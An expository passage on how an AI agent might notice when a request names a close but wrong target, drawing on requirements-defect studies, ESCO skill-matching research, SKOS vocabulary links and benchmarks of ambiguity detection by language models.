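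So the 205 leaves out some near misses, like the cooling fan, and includes plain mistakes, such as a "less than" sign where the author needed "greater than". The proportions also don't hold for other projects. Langenfeld and colleagues cite an earlier study of two much smaller specifications in which about 60% of the defects came from demands that nobody had written down, whereas 26% of the defects at Bosch were classed as incomplete.

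The classification itself is also somewhat unstable. To test it, the researchers compared independent classifications of 16 randomly chosen reports, which agreed on 75% of them. Some agreement would happen by luck, so they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement score is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.57, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of the reports. This is usually labeled moderate agreement, but 16 reports is a very small sample. The two main classifiers, a student and a doctoral student, could also ask an engineer who had been on the project from the start, so someone classifying an agent's instructions from the text alone would probably do worse.

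Reviewers missed about 15% of the incorrect requirements and about 15% of the ambiguous ones. This is weak evidence that wrong objectives are no harder to spot than ambiguous ones, because one person classified the defects found in reviews and another classified those found later, and the figures include only defects that somebody eventually found. Langenfeld and colleagues expect few undiscovered critical defects, since the converter had passed thorough testing at Bosch and at the customer. However, part of the Bosch team derived its test cases from these same requirements, and a test derived from a near-miss requirement checks for the wrong behavior, so it will not reveal the defect.

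### How an ambiguity becomes a near miss

Some near misses begin as ambiguities that a reader settles without noticing. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) describes how this happens when an engineer translates an ordinary sentence into a formal language. The engineer writes down one reading of the sentence, and if it is not the intended one, the formal requirement is unambiguous but wrong. The customer's experts often cannot read the formal language well enough to object.

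Their main example, taken from Parnas, Asmis and Madey, concerns a tank in which the water level varies continually. The pumps must be shut off if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". This could refer to the mean level over the past four seconds, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared levels) or the minimum. With invented readings of 99, 106, 104, 108 and 103 meters over four seconds, the first three measures are above 100 meters and would shut off the pumps, but the minimum is 99 meters and would leave them running.

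| Reading of the requirement | Value in meters | Do the pumps shut off? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean level above 100 | 104.0 | Yes |
| Median level above 100 | 104.0 | Yes |
| Root mean square above 100 | 104.0 | Yes |
| Minimum level above 100 | 99.0 | No |

The software engineers assumed the minimum without saying so. Under that reading, when the tank has large, fast waves, the water can be dangerously high while the pumps keep running, because every trough resets the count. According to Kamsties and colleagues, engineers in many other fields would have taken the root mean square as standard. Each group could have found its own reading obvious.

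Once the engineers have written "minimum level" into a formal specification, the specification meets the IEEE tests for being unambiguous, consistent and verifiable. Searching it for ambiguity is useless because the ambiguity was in the sentence it replaced. An agent does the same thing when it turns a request into a database query, so it should also follow IEEE's advice to keep the ordinary-language description next to any formal version, because without the original sentence nobody can see that there was a choice between meanings.

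Kamsties and colleagues distinguish ambiguities that any careful reader can see from those that depend on knowledge of the project. "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours" is in the first group, because it could mean showing a forecast or displaying current conditions for a full day. The second group includes an instruction that pressing two buttons turns an alarm off. This could mean silencing the alarm that is sounding or disabling alarms altogether, and both are sensible features. One requirements document contained 54 ambiguities of the second kind and only 4 of the first. This single example suggests that a checker with good English but no knowledge of the project would miss most ambiguities.

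Many review checklists ask whether a requirement is ambiguous. Kamsties and colleagues object that this is little help to a reader who has already settled on one meaning. They instead gave reviewers descriptions of particular kinds of ambiguity to look for, and tested this with students at two German universities. Students who built a formal model from a requirements document noticed 9% of its ambiguities. Teams of three reviewers, spending four and a half hours in total, found 18% with a general version of the new technique and 25% with a version designed for the type of system. Kamsties and colleagues think comparing several people's independent readings works best, but is practical only for small sets of requirements.

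Even in the best of these results, three-quarters of the ambiguities went undetected. Kamsties and colleagues are not alarmed, because the students who built models interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. That is fair for the 72%. The students may have noticed some of the remaining 28%, but the others went into the models as clear but wrong requirements, with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones.

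### Faults and the errors behind them

The IEEE classes describe what is wrong with the text, and NASA's list of 13 categories does the same in more detail. Hayes's *Building a Requirement Fault Taxonomy* describes how researchers developed the list by examining requirement faults in six systems, including the International Space Station. They intended it to help projects choose verification and validation techniques.

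Its "incorrect" category covers wrong external constants, wrong descriptions of inputs or outputs, a wrong initial state and wrong assignment of resources. A forgotten placeholder from the Bosch project would count as a wrong external constant, but a sentence that names the wrong group of customers has no obvious place. The list puts "improper translation" under "ambiguous", so a near miss introduced when someone rewrote a requirement could be classified as ambiguity. It also counts external conflicts as inconsistency. If these include conflicts with higher-level documents, IEEE would classify those conflicts as incorrectness. Two careful teams could therefore classify the same near miss differently and run different checks on it.

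Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, classify causes instead. They use "error" for a defect in someone's thinking, "fault" for its appearance in a document or program, and "failure" for behavior of the running system that departs from what its users expect. In the October case, the error is the manager's belief that "cancelled" means "left", the fault is the word in her request, and the failure is the 1,200 emails.

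From 149 papers in software engineering and psychology, they derived 14 classes of error in three groups:

- **People:** poor communication, missing participants, lack of knowledge about the field or the application, mistakes in carrying out a process, and other limits of human cognition.
- **Process:** unsuitable methods, poor management, and weaknesses in gathering, analyzing or tracing requirements.
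- **Documentation:** poor organization, failure to use a standard, and mistakes in writing down something that the author understood.

Several of Walia and Carver's examples are near misses. In one, a loan system should handle transactions in the order requests arrive, but the requirements specify the order processing finishes. A programmer would accept either rule. Walia and Carver trace the fault to a misunderstanding of how the transactions should be ordered. In another example, a requirements author understands that ordinary and very large loans need different treatment but records the same information for both.

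The cause of a defect affects where else to look for similar ones. One error can produce several faults, so if the manager misunderstands "cancelled", her other requests and reports may contain the same mistake. A typing slip is less likely to recur unless somebody copies the text. Langenfeld and colleagues attribute many of the wording defects at Bosch to engineers who reused requirements that already contained them.

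Walia and Carver summarize three experiments on whether thinking about errors helps inspectors, all with students at Mississippi State University. In the first, which used an early version of the error classes, students inspected a requirements document they had written. They were then trained to trace faults to errors and classify the errors, and all of them found considerably more faults when they inspected the document again. A second look alone might have had the same effect, so the next experiment added a control group that inspected its document twice without using the classes. The students who used the classes did significantly better on the second inspection. In a third experiment, a researcher watched the students at work, and the results also favored the method.

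This is reasonable evidence that looking for causes helps people, or at least students, find more faults. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit came from the 14 classes and how much from training and extra thought about the document. They also counted faults of every kind, so they do not show whether the method helps with near misses. A later study, *Evaluating the Usefulness of Requirement Error Taxonomy as a Defect Prevention Technique*, found that participants who spotted more errors in one document made fewer in their own, but this may be because stronger students are better at both.

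Langenfeld and colleagues tried to apply the error classes to the converter project at Bosch but gave up because the results changed with the analyst. A likely reason is that the Mississippi students were examining their own documents and could remember what they had been thinking, whereas the Bosch analysts had only the defect reports. An agent is in the same position as the Bosch analysts. It can see the word "cancelled", but it would have to ask the manager what she thought it meant.

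### Sorting four requests

So classifying the fault is more practical for an agent than guessing at its cause. The table applies the IEEE classes to the win-back request, two requests from earlier examples, and an invented one about invoices.

| Request | Class | Can the wording reveal the defect? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the win-back offer to everyone who cancelled in October | Incorrect | No | Compare the request with the campaign plan, or show the manager whom it would reach |
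| Schedule an important meeting for "next Friday" | Ambiguous | Yes, if the reader notices the second meaning | Compare two independent readings, or ask for the date |
| Transfer money to a person, with no account number | Incomplete | Yes | List the details that the action needs and ask for any that are missing |
| Delete all invoices from last year and keep every invoice for seven years | Inconsistent | Yes | Compare the instructions with each other and ask which takes priority |

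An agent can run the last two checks on every request with little effort, because they need only the request and a list of what the action requires. The check for the win-back request needs a second document or some of the manager's time. The agent will also find it hard to tell which requests need that check, since a sound request and a near miss can both pass all the others.

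## Listing the neighbors of a named target

An agent needs some idea of what the right word might be before it can check whether "cancelled" is the wrong one. Similarly, software that reads job advertisements has to match a phrase from an ad to an entry on a standard list of skills, where several other entries may look almost as good.

The main example is ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations), a European Union list with about 13,900 skills. Each skill has a preferred label and a description, and most also have alternative labels. Many of the skills are close in meaning. For example, "supervise staff", "lead others", "supervise dental staff" and "manage zoo staff" are four separate skills. A UK government evaluation named overlap between entries as a weakness.

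Wrong matches can look plausible. In *Entity Linking in the Job Market Domain*, Zhang, van der Goot and Plank (2024) trained two models to link phrases from job ads to ESCO. One model linked "You can ride a bike" to "drive two-wheeled vehicles", and the other linked it to "sell bicycles". Few people would question the second match if the ad came from a bicycle shop.

The comparison with the manager's request is imperfect. Most people who write job ads have never looked at ESCO, so the software is designed for loose wording. But "cancelled" has a fixed meaning at the manager's company, so the agent has to consider neighboring concepts even though the word matches one exactly.

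### From 13,900 skills to a short list

*MELO* (Retyk, Gascó and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual two-step approach. Candidate generation is a fast step meant to find every relevant candidate, and a slower reranking step is then meant to put the best ones at the top.

In the first step, a model turns each skill into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the phrase from the ad and then compares the two lists, usually by their cosine similarity:

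cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the size of the numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (Sun, 2026) uses lists of 128 numbers. A system can compute the embeddings of all the ESCO skills in advance, so comparing a new phrase with every skill takes little time.

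Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, used this step to prepare the WorkRB challenge, a contest in matching text to ESCO. Keeping the 2,000 nearest skills for each text retained 96.6% of the answers people had chosen. Some of the losses were odd, such as the programming language Java, which ranked 3,681st for "java reactis web-services".

The choice of text to embed also matters. In *Enhancing Job Matching*, Saroglou, Diamantaras and colleagues (2025) got their best results for skills by embedding only the preferred label. The top result was then correct for 22% of sentences, compared with 12% when they embedded only the description. For occupations, the label and description together worked best.

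In the second step, a reranker reads the phrase and a candidate together, so it can pick up details that are lost when a model turns each text into numbers separately. It cannot recover a candidate that the first step missed. One entry in the WorkRB challenge applied a large reranker to the results of a simple keyword search and scored 0.289 out of 1, while the winner scored 0.846.

A list of candidates is also more useful than a single guess. Among the models Zhang and colleagues tested, the highest first-choice accuracy was 24%, but that model's first 32 choices included the correct answer 49% of the time. Newer systems do better, but an agent looking for neighbors still needs the list.

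### Learning from close wrong answers

A model that has only learned to tell cycling from accounting may still confuse riding bicycles with selling them. Researchers therefore train matching models on *hard negatives*, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one.

Sun's training method shows why these matter. For a sentence t, a correct skill s⁺ and a wrong skill s⁻, the model receives the penalty

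max(0, 0.5 − sim(t, s⁺) + sim(t, s⁻)),

where sim is the cosine similarity. Suppose the correct skill has a similarity of 0.8. If the wrong skill is unrelated and has a similarity of 0.1, the sum is −0.2, so the penalty is zero and the model learns nothing. If the wrong skill is a neighbor with a similarity of 0.7, the penalty is 0.4, and training pushes the two skills apart.

Zhang and colleagues took hard negatives from the ten skills that their model ranked highest for each training example. *SkillRouter* (2026), a paper on choosing add-on "skills" for AI agents, pairs each request with ten wrong answers. Four are close in meaning, three share words with the request, two come from the same category as the right answer, and one is random. The paper describes the first four as "semantically close but functionally distinct", which is nearly a definition of a neighbor.

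Tests also need wrong answers that are close to the right one. In *Enhancing PLM Performance on Labour Market Tasks*, Vrolijk and Graus (2023) built 27,792 yes-or-no questions about whether an ESCO description fits a label. Half of the questions used a wrong description chosen at random, so a model could answer most of the questions correctly without telling neighbors apart.

Some hard negatives are actually correct answers. The winner of the WorkRB challenge trained a model on yes-or-no labels, and it performed worse than before. In the part of the ranking that the negatives came from, 60–72% of the items labeled wrong deserved credit. *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026) reports a similar problem with add-ons for AI agents, where 88.6% of 88 test requests had more than one suitable answer. Whoever prepares the training data has to know which close concepts are really different, and for a company's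 own vocabulary, perhaps only its staff know this.

### The four questions of the WorkRB challenge

Earlier tests of skill matching accepted only the few skills a person had chosen and counted all others as equally wrong. Veys and colleagues wanted finer grades. A three-way scale had already failed because its middle category, "acceptable", mixed near misses with overly broad skills and with correct skills the person had not listed. Asking for a grade from 0 to 4 risks inconsistency, since two people may draw the line between "relevant" and "somewhat relevant" differently.

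They split the grade into four yes-or-no questions, which a language model answers in order. The first "no" sets the grade. Their example is a job-ad sentence for which a person had chosen "use CADD software" (CADD software is used for design and drafting).

| Question | Grade if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is the skill in the same broad occupational domain? | 0 | design hair style |
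| Does the sentence mention or directly imply the activity? | 1 | test materials |
| Is the skill at the right level of detail? | 2 | use ICT systems |
| Is it equivalent to a skill that a person already chose? | 3 | design engineering components |

A skill that passes all four, such as "use CAD software", gets a 4. The model receives each skill's description as well as its label.

The questions took several rounds to get right. At first the model rejected "manage ICT project" for a sentence about project management because it marked the activity as missing, when the difference was in the level of detail. The organizers told it to reduce each skill to a verb and a noun before answering the second question. They also added a rule that a general phrase never implies a specific member of the group, so "a modern programming language" does not imply Python.

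To check the grades, a human expert graded 280 sentence-skill pairs without seeing the model's answers. The same model also graded these pairs in one step, with and without an explanation. The agreement score in the table is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

| Method | Agreement with the expert | Same grade | Average distance in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
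| Four questions | 0.686 | 58.6% | 0.529 |
| One step, with explanation | 0.618 | 52.5% | 0.654 |
| One step, grade only | 0.631 | 46.1% | 0.675 |

The four questions did modestly better on every measure. Against the grade-only version, the difference in agreement could be due to chance, but the difference in average distance probably isn't. Grades from the four questions were higher than the expert's for 29% of pairs and lower for 12%. When listing neighbors, it is better to grade too high than too low, because a missing candidate may be the intended target, while an extra one takes some attention to review.

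The expert could not see which skills people had originally chosen, so Veys and colleagues had to merge grades 3 and 4. The check therefore did not directly test the fourth question, which separates an equivalent concept from a neighbor. The only support for that question is indirect. On a scale that ended at 3, the expert's scores averaged 2.63 for skills the model rated as equivalent and 2.22 for those it rated as correct but different.

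### What yes-or-no scoring missed

The organizers kept 154 submissions after removing those that appeared to have used the public test answers. They used the new grades to score each submission on its first 100 skills per text, then compared the result with an older yes-or-no score. The two scores broadly agreed across all submissions, but their rankings of the twelve best teams were almost unrelated (correlation 0.06).

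One mid-table system beat the winner on the yes-or-no score. It was slightly better at finding the human answers, but for 15% of texts it also put a skill from an unrelated domain among its first five, compared with 4% for the winner. The mid-table system proposed "operate cutting equipment" for a software "cut-over" and "computational fluid dynamics" for "microsoft-dynamics". A yes-or-no score barely changes with such errors, because it depends on where the human answers appear in the ranking, not on what else is there. Human answers also tend to share words with the text, so a system that matches words finds many of them without understanding the text or the answers.

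Most of these hidden errors are irrelevant matches, such as cutting equipment offered as a neighbor of a software launch. Veys and colleagues found that the systems differed mainly in how many irrelevant matches they returned, which took up 9 of the first 100 places for the winner and 34 to 37 for two existing models. The challenge is therefore good evidence that graded scoring exposes bad matches, but weaker evidence that today's systems can separate close ones. Language models also produced the grades and powered many of the leading systems, so part of a high score may reflect similarities in how the models judge matches.

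### Labels that name a neighbor of their own description

Some of ESCO's own labels are near misses. "Guide staff" sounds like general people management, but its description is about keeping a team informed of "rules and regulations regarding to grants". An employer who picked it by its label would be asking for grant administration experience. In the challenge, the model scored "guide staff" against 1,873 texts and never gave it more than a 2, even for "strong people management or team leadership skills". "Apply conflict management" also sounds general, but its description concerns "a problematic gambling situation".

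Alternative labels can also be wrong. Veys and colleagues looked for alternative labels that share few words with the preferred label and found 14,423 among ESCO's 85,270. They read 30 of these pairs and found that about 10% were not valid. ESCO lists "be aware of professional standards and limitations" as another name for attending to fitness clients under controlled health conditions, which is a related but different skill. It also lists "appraise sizable goods" for "assess seizable goods", apparently a typo. The sample is small, so the 10% figure is a rough estimate. The rate for ESCO as a whole is probably lower, because pairs that share few words are the most likely to be wrong.

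The organizers then removed pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5, about a fifth of the total. This filters out synonyms that differ greatly in meaning from the original, but it would not filter out "guide staff", because the label and the description are both about leading a team.

An agent can run into the same problem in a database. A column called "cancelled" may hold the date a customer switched off renewal, the date service ended or something else, and the agent can tell which only from the column's documentation or the code that fills it. Labels are useful for finding candidates, as Saroglou's results suggest, but an agent should compare the candidates by their definitions.

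### Exact, close, broader and narrower

An agent that has found a neighbor needs to record how the two concepts are related. Many people who connect one standard list to another do this with the links in W3C's *SKOS Reference*, a web standard for publishing vocabularies. The examples here are invented and start from "switched off renewal".

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The two are interchangeable for a wide range of searches | Turned off auto-renew |
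| Close | The two are interchangeable for some searches | Service ended |
| Broader | The other concept covers more | Changed a renewal setting |
| Narrower | The other concept covers less | Switched off renewal on an annual plan |

If A is an exact match for B and B is an exact match for C, then A is an exact match for C. W3C does not allow the same inference for close matches, because small differences add up. "Switched off renewal" is close to "service ended", which is close to "account closed", but many people who switch off renewal keep their accounts open for months.

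The crosswalk between ESCO and O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, uses these links. It covers occupations but not skills. According to the European Commission, a model suggested ten ESCO occupations for each O\*NET occupation, and a member of the ESCO team chose the type of link for every pair. A second person checked each choice, a third joined if the two disagreed, and the Department of Labor reviewed the results. The best of three models ranked 85% of the exact matches first. People still had to choose the links because a similarity score does not show whether a concept is the same, broader or merely close.

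Many occupations have no clear counterpart. When Retyk and colleagues turned the crosswalk into a test, they kept only the 633 of about 1,016 occupations that had a single exact match or, failing that, a single narrower one. They dropped, among others, occupations with several exact matches and occupations with only close or broader ones.

Recording "close" terms as the "same" causes errors when software draws conclusions from the link. Suppose one of the subscription company's systems lists everyone who has "cancelled", and another contains the rule that people whose "service ended" have no access. Both systems are correct, but if someone records the two terms as the same, the software will wrongly conclude that the 600 customers who still have paid time left have no access.

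Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, measured this effect in vocabularies for government data, buildings, energy and other fields. Matching software proposed 90 links, mostly exact ones. An automatic check compared the position of each concept in its own vocabulary and weakened 56 of the links, for instance from "exact" to "narrower". The original 90 links implied 526 new claims about which concepts include which, and the links left after the check implied none. Human review alone left 73, because a reviewer who accepts that two concepts are the same does not see everything that follows from it.

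The automatic check let through a link between two different meanings of "Element", which a person had to reject. In one vocabulary "Element" is the most general category of all, and in the other it is a component of a building. Another mismatch, over the word "floor", caused no problems until Rovai merged three building vocabularies that had each passed separately. Five concepts then had contradictory definitions, so nothing could belong to them. These results show how far the effects of one overstated link can spread through connected data, but they don't measure how much it harms the people who use the data.

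### When the intended target is not on the list

A ranking always has a first place, even when it doesn't contain the right answer. In the ads that Zhang and colleagues used, 813 of 1,824 test phrases (45%) had no ESCO entry attached. Saroglou and colleagues counted 981 such phrases out of 2,406 in the same underlying data, and removed them before testing how well their system matched whole sentences. Retyk and colleagues left the problem out of their test.

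The 45% combines skills with no ESCO entry, phrases too vague to match, and phrases that a program failed to locate in the text, so it isn't the share of skills missing from ESCO. An agent would need to treat these cases differently, for example by getting more detail when a phrase is vague and using another list when an entry is missing.

Some skills have no entry because they are newer than the list. According to the European Commission, new skills enter ESCO only in major updates, and version 1.2.0 came out in May 2024. The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1* (2025) corrected translations and removed duplicate labels but added no new concepts. A skill that employers began asking for in 2025 may therefore have several neighbors in ESCO but no entry of its own.

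One remedy is to set a minimum similarity score, as in Sun's system, which returns nothing if no skill reaches the minimum. This works when everything on the list is far from the phrase, but a neighbor of the missing skill may well score above the minimum. Some record-matching systems also allow an "uncertain" verdict that sends the case to a person, which reduces the risk that an agent acts on the wrong record.

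The manager could have the same problem. If she means people who left because of the price, and no column records why people leave, every filter the agent can build will select some other group. The agent's list of candidates should therefore include "none of these".

### Neighbors of "cancelled"

ESCO gives a matching system a ready-made list, but an agent at the subscription company would have to assemble one. It could take candidates from the database's columns, the company's glossary and earlier campaigns, and add others that a language model suggests. It could then ask the four questions about each candidate, using the whole request as the text and "switched off renewal in October" as the known answer. The candidates in this table are invented.

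| Candidate group | First "no" | Grade | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a support appointment in October | Domain | 0 | Drops it |
| Moved to a cheaper plan in October | Activity | 1 | Drops it |
| Had any change of subscription status in October | Level of detail | 2 | Keeps it as broader |
| Switched off renewal on an annual plan in October | Level of detail | 2 | Keeps it as narrower |
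| Service ended in October | Equivalence | 3 | Keeps it as close |
| Closed their account in October | Equivalence | 3 | Keeps it as close |
| Turned off auto-renew in October | None | 4 | Treats it as the same group |

Answering the second question requires reading the whole request. "Win-back offer" implies that service has ended, which "cancelled" alone does not. An agent that looked up only "cancelled" would drop the group the manager means.

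A grade of 4 is the best result in the challenge, but here it only identifies another name for the stated target. The neighbors are the candidates graded 3 and some of those graded 2. An agent should not discard a candidate just because it is broader or narrower than the target, since authors can also get the scope wrong, as with the cooling-fan requirement at Bosch.

The agent can use the company's data to answer the fourth question. Half of the 1,200 customers who switched off renewal in October still had service at the end of the month, so the two groups are not the same. If the comparison had shown no difference, the agent could have taken "service ended" off the list.

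Using the four questions in this way is an inference from research on job ads. Veys and colleagues write that their method "transfers directly" to other recommendation tasks in which people have marked a few right answers in a large vocabulary. An instruction to an agent differs because there is usually no finished vocabulary, and the one marked answer is the word that may be wrong. *SkillRouter* and *SkillSelect-Serve* are closer to AI agents, but they cover picking the right tool for a request and assume the request itself is correct.

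A direct test would start with real requests whose authors have confirmed what they meant, including some that named a neighbor. One system would list alternatives using the four questions, and another would ask a language model what else the author might have meant. The researchers would count how often the intended target appeared on each list and how many candidates the author would have to read to find it. They should include requests whose intended target matches no existing column, and record which of the four questions removed the intended target when it was missing. The second question is the most likely to remove it, because it discards anything the request does not mention or imply, and an author who used the wrong word may have given no other clue to the right one.

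## Noticing that a neighbor may have been named

An agent that has listed the neighbors of "cancelled" still has to judge whether the manager meant one of them, and her sentence gives it little reason to ask. People often miss a wrong word even when they know the right one, and they are more likely to miss it when the two are close in meaning.

### Why close substitutes go unnoticed

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They also found that people notice the wrong word more often when its meaning is further from that of the right one. One explanation is that readers look for only a partial match between a word and what they remember, and Moses matches well enough because he is also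 an Old Testament leader.

People who answer "two" correct the question without noticing and answer the one the speaker meant to ask. The same habit is risky when a person checks instructions for a machine. A teammate who reads "cancelled" as "left" will approve the manager's request, and the agent will then take "cancelled" literally. The wrong word is also harder for the teammate to notice, because the October request contradicts nothing, whereas the question about Moses and the ark contradicts a fact the listener knows.

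Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, tried a version of the test on two early chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the open-source Vicuna. They used 54 trivia questions, some with the right word, some with a closely related wrong word and some with a more distantly related one. One question asked in which Charles Schulz comic strip Snoopy is a black and white dog (the right word), cat or mouse. The instructions told the models to reply "wrong" if they found an error, and included an example of one. The researchers asked each model each question 1,000 times.

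| Word in the question | Example | ChatGPT reported an error | Vicuna reported an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right word | dog | 0% | 0.2% |
| Close impostor | cat | 13% | 2.2% |
| More distant impostor | mouse | 17% | 1.7% |

ChatGPT missed more than four in five of the errors, despite instructions to look for them. Like people, it caught fewer of the close impostors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded questions that earlier papers had used as examples. Both models date from early 2023, so the figures are not a guide to current models.

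*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) tested four older models, from BERT to GPT-3, on sentences such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take this as advice to treat every head injury, but it literally means that every head injury should be ignored. None of the models consistently made the same mistake as people or reliably recognized what was wrong with such sentences.

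### Comparing independent readings

A second reader can expose a choice that the first made without noticing. An engineer from another field could have done this for the water-tank requirement. This is why Kamsties and colleagues favored comparing several people's readings.

Some requirements engineers use disagreement to decide which ambiguities matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) adopts Chantree and colleagues' distinction between *nocuous* ambiguities, which are likely to lead people to different interpretations, and *innocuous* ones, which look suspicious but are usually interpreted the same way. By this standard the October request is innocuous, since everyone at the company reads "cancelled" alike.

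A language model can easily supply extra readings of a request, because running it several times usually gives different outputs. It is harder to tell whether two outputs differ in meaning or only in wording. This is easier when the outputs are programs, since anyone can run them on the same input and compare the results.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, built a benchmark called Orchid around this idea. They count a requirement as ambiguous for programming only if it has two plausible interpretations, A and B, and at least one input x for which the correct outputs differ:

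F_A(x) ≠ F_B(x).

An instruction to remove duplicate occurrences from the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 meets this condition. A program that keeps one copy of each number returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, while a program that drops every number that appears more than once returns 1, 3, 5.

Orchid starts from 1,304 programming tasks with clear descriptions. A language model rewrote each description in four ways, with a different type of ambiguity each time, and people checked 1,312 of the 5,216 results one by one. To measure disagreement, Yang and colleagues had each of five models write five programs per description, ran the programs on the same tests, and calculated

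conflict rate = pairs of programs with different test results / all pairs of programs.

Five programs make ten pairs. If three of them keep one copy of each number and two drop the repeated numbers, six pairs conflict and the rate is 60%. These are the average rates for one of the sets that people had checked:

| Source of the programs | Clear descriptions | Ambiguous descriptions |
|---|---|---|
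| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 6% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 | 17% | 21% |
| CodeLlama | 24% | 39% |
| All five models together | 31% | 36% |

Ambiguity raised the conflict rate for every model, so a conflict is some evidence of ambiguity. But clear descriptions also produced conflicts, presumably because some of the programs had bugs, and combining models added more. On a harder set of tasks, the combined rate was 51% for clear descriptions and 57% for ambiguous ones, so an agent that treated every conflict as a sign of ambiguity would question many clear requests. The models in the study came out between March 2023 and January 2025. Conflicts should be a more reliable sign of ambiguity with models that write fewer faulty programs.

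A cleaner signal doesn't help detect a near miss. Suppose an agent writes ten database queries for the October request, and all ten filter on the cancellation date. None of the 45 pairs conflict, so the conflict rate is zero and the request passes. A hundred queries would probably agree too, and ten careful newcomers to the company would probably read the request the same way. Repeated readings measure how uncertain readers are about the words, so they can't reveal that the manager chose the wrong ones.

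Independent readings might still help if the readers had different information. One copy of the model could see the whole request, while another saw it with "cancelled" blanked out and had to work out which customers should get an October win-back offer. If the first copy selected the 1,200 who switched off renewal and the second selected the 900 whose service ended, only 600 customers would be on both lists. The Orchid experiments did not test this suggestion.

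### When the target does not fit its purpose

The blanked-out request could work because the purpose carries information that the word does not. An agent can also look for the mismatch directly, using the purpose, last month's mailing list, or the fact that half of the people on the new list still have service. The suspiciously easy solutions to some Erdős problems were a similar clue.

Such clues don't prove that the word is wrong, because some companies do send offers to customers who have switched off renewal, to try to change their minds. One way to weigh a clue is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

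Suppose, using invented numbers, that when staff at the company write "cancelled" in a request, they mean "service ended" 10% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of requests about people whose service ended are for win-back offers, compared with 5% of requests about people who switched off renewal. A request is then 12 times as likely to be for a win-back offer if its author used the wrong word.

Out of 200 requests that contain "cancelled", 20 use the wrong word and 180 use the right one. Of the 20, 12 are for win-back offers, and of the 180, 9 are. So 12 of the 21 win-back requests, or about 57%, use the wrong word. The same calculation as a formula is

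P(wrong word | win-back) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 0.57.

The purpose raises the probability of a mistake from 10% to slightly better than even. There is still a 43% chance that the manager meant what she wrote. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, called the *prior*:

| Prior probability of the wrong word | Purpose is 3 times likelier with the wrong word | Purpose is 12 times likelier with the wrong word |
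|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10% | 25% | 57% |
| 30% | 56% | 84% |

An agent can add a second clue by multiplying the odds again. If last month's mailing list were four times likelier under the wrong-word explanation, the odds would go from 12:9 to 48:9, or 84%. But this is valid only if the two clues are independent once the intended group is known. Last month's offer was also a win-back offer, which is probably why it went to people whose service had ended, so multiplying would count much of the same evidence twice. The example also considers only one neighbor. If the manager might have meant "closed their account", the agent needs a separate prior for that possibility.

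People seem to do a rough version of this calculation when a sentence sounds wrong. "The mother gave the candle the daughter" makes sense if the speaker left out "to", and "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" makes sense if the speaker added it. People repair the first kind of sentence more often, probably because they expect speakers to drop words more often than add them. In tests by Cai and colleagues, ChatGPT showed the same pattern, reading 92% of the first kind and 56% of the second as if the speaker had made a slip. Unlike the October request, though, both sentences are absurd as they stand.

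A company could estimate the prior by counting how often someone later corrected a request that contained "cancelled", but the count would be too low because it would miss mistakes that nobody noticed. A better method would be to pick past requests at random and ask the people who wrote them which customers they meant. The answers would also show how often each group receives a win-back offer, which supplies the other two figures.

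*Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (Unterbusch and Vogelsang, 2026) describes a way to collect such judgments during ordinary work. The method checks requirements for weak words such as "certain" and "appropriate", which are harmless in some sentences and defects in others. A language model explains each verdict, a person accepts or corrects it, and the most similar past cases guide the model's verdict on a new requirement.

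A simulation of the process used GPT-4.1 mini on 1,266 requirements from Mercedes-Benz, half of which the company's testing engineers had marked as defective. With no past cases, the model caught nearly all the defects, but only 57% of its warnings were right. With a pool of 20 cases and their explanations, 68% of its warnings were right and it still caught 97% of the defects. Larger pools made little difference.

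A pool of this kind could help an agent learn how a particular company uses "cancelled". But the Mercedes-Benz data can't provide a prior for how often requirements are defective, because Unterbusch and Vogelsang balanced it so that half were. If only 10% of the requirements were defective and the model made errors at the same rates, about 19% of its warnings would be right instead of 68%.

### Language models as reviewers

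A simpler approach would be to ask a language model whether a request contains a mistake. Yang and colleagues tried this on the clear and ambiguous descriptions in Orchid. Most of the models flagged most of the ambiguous descriptions, but their *precision*, the share of warnings that were right, was only about 50%. Since each ambiguous description has a clear counterpart, a model that flagged everything would have about the same precision.

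On one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the descriptions that contained an ambiguous word, but its precision of 51% implies that it also flagged about 94% of the clear ones. On another set, it reported a problem in 98% of the descriptions with ambiguous grammar, but for about three-quarters of those it did not identify the phrase responsible. A warning that vague about the October request would not direct an agent to check the word "cancelled".

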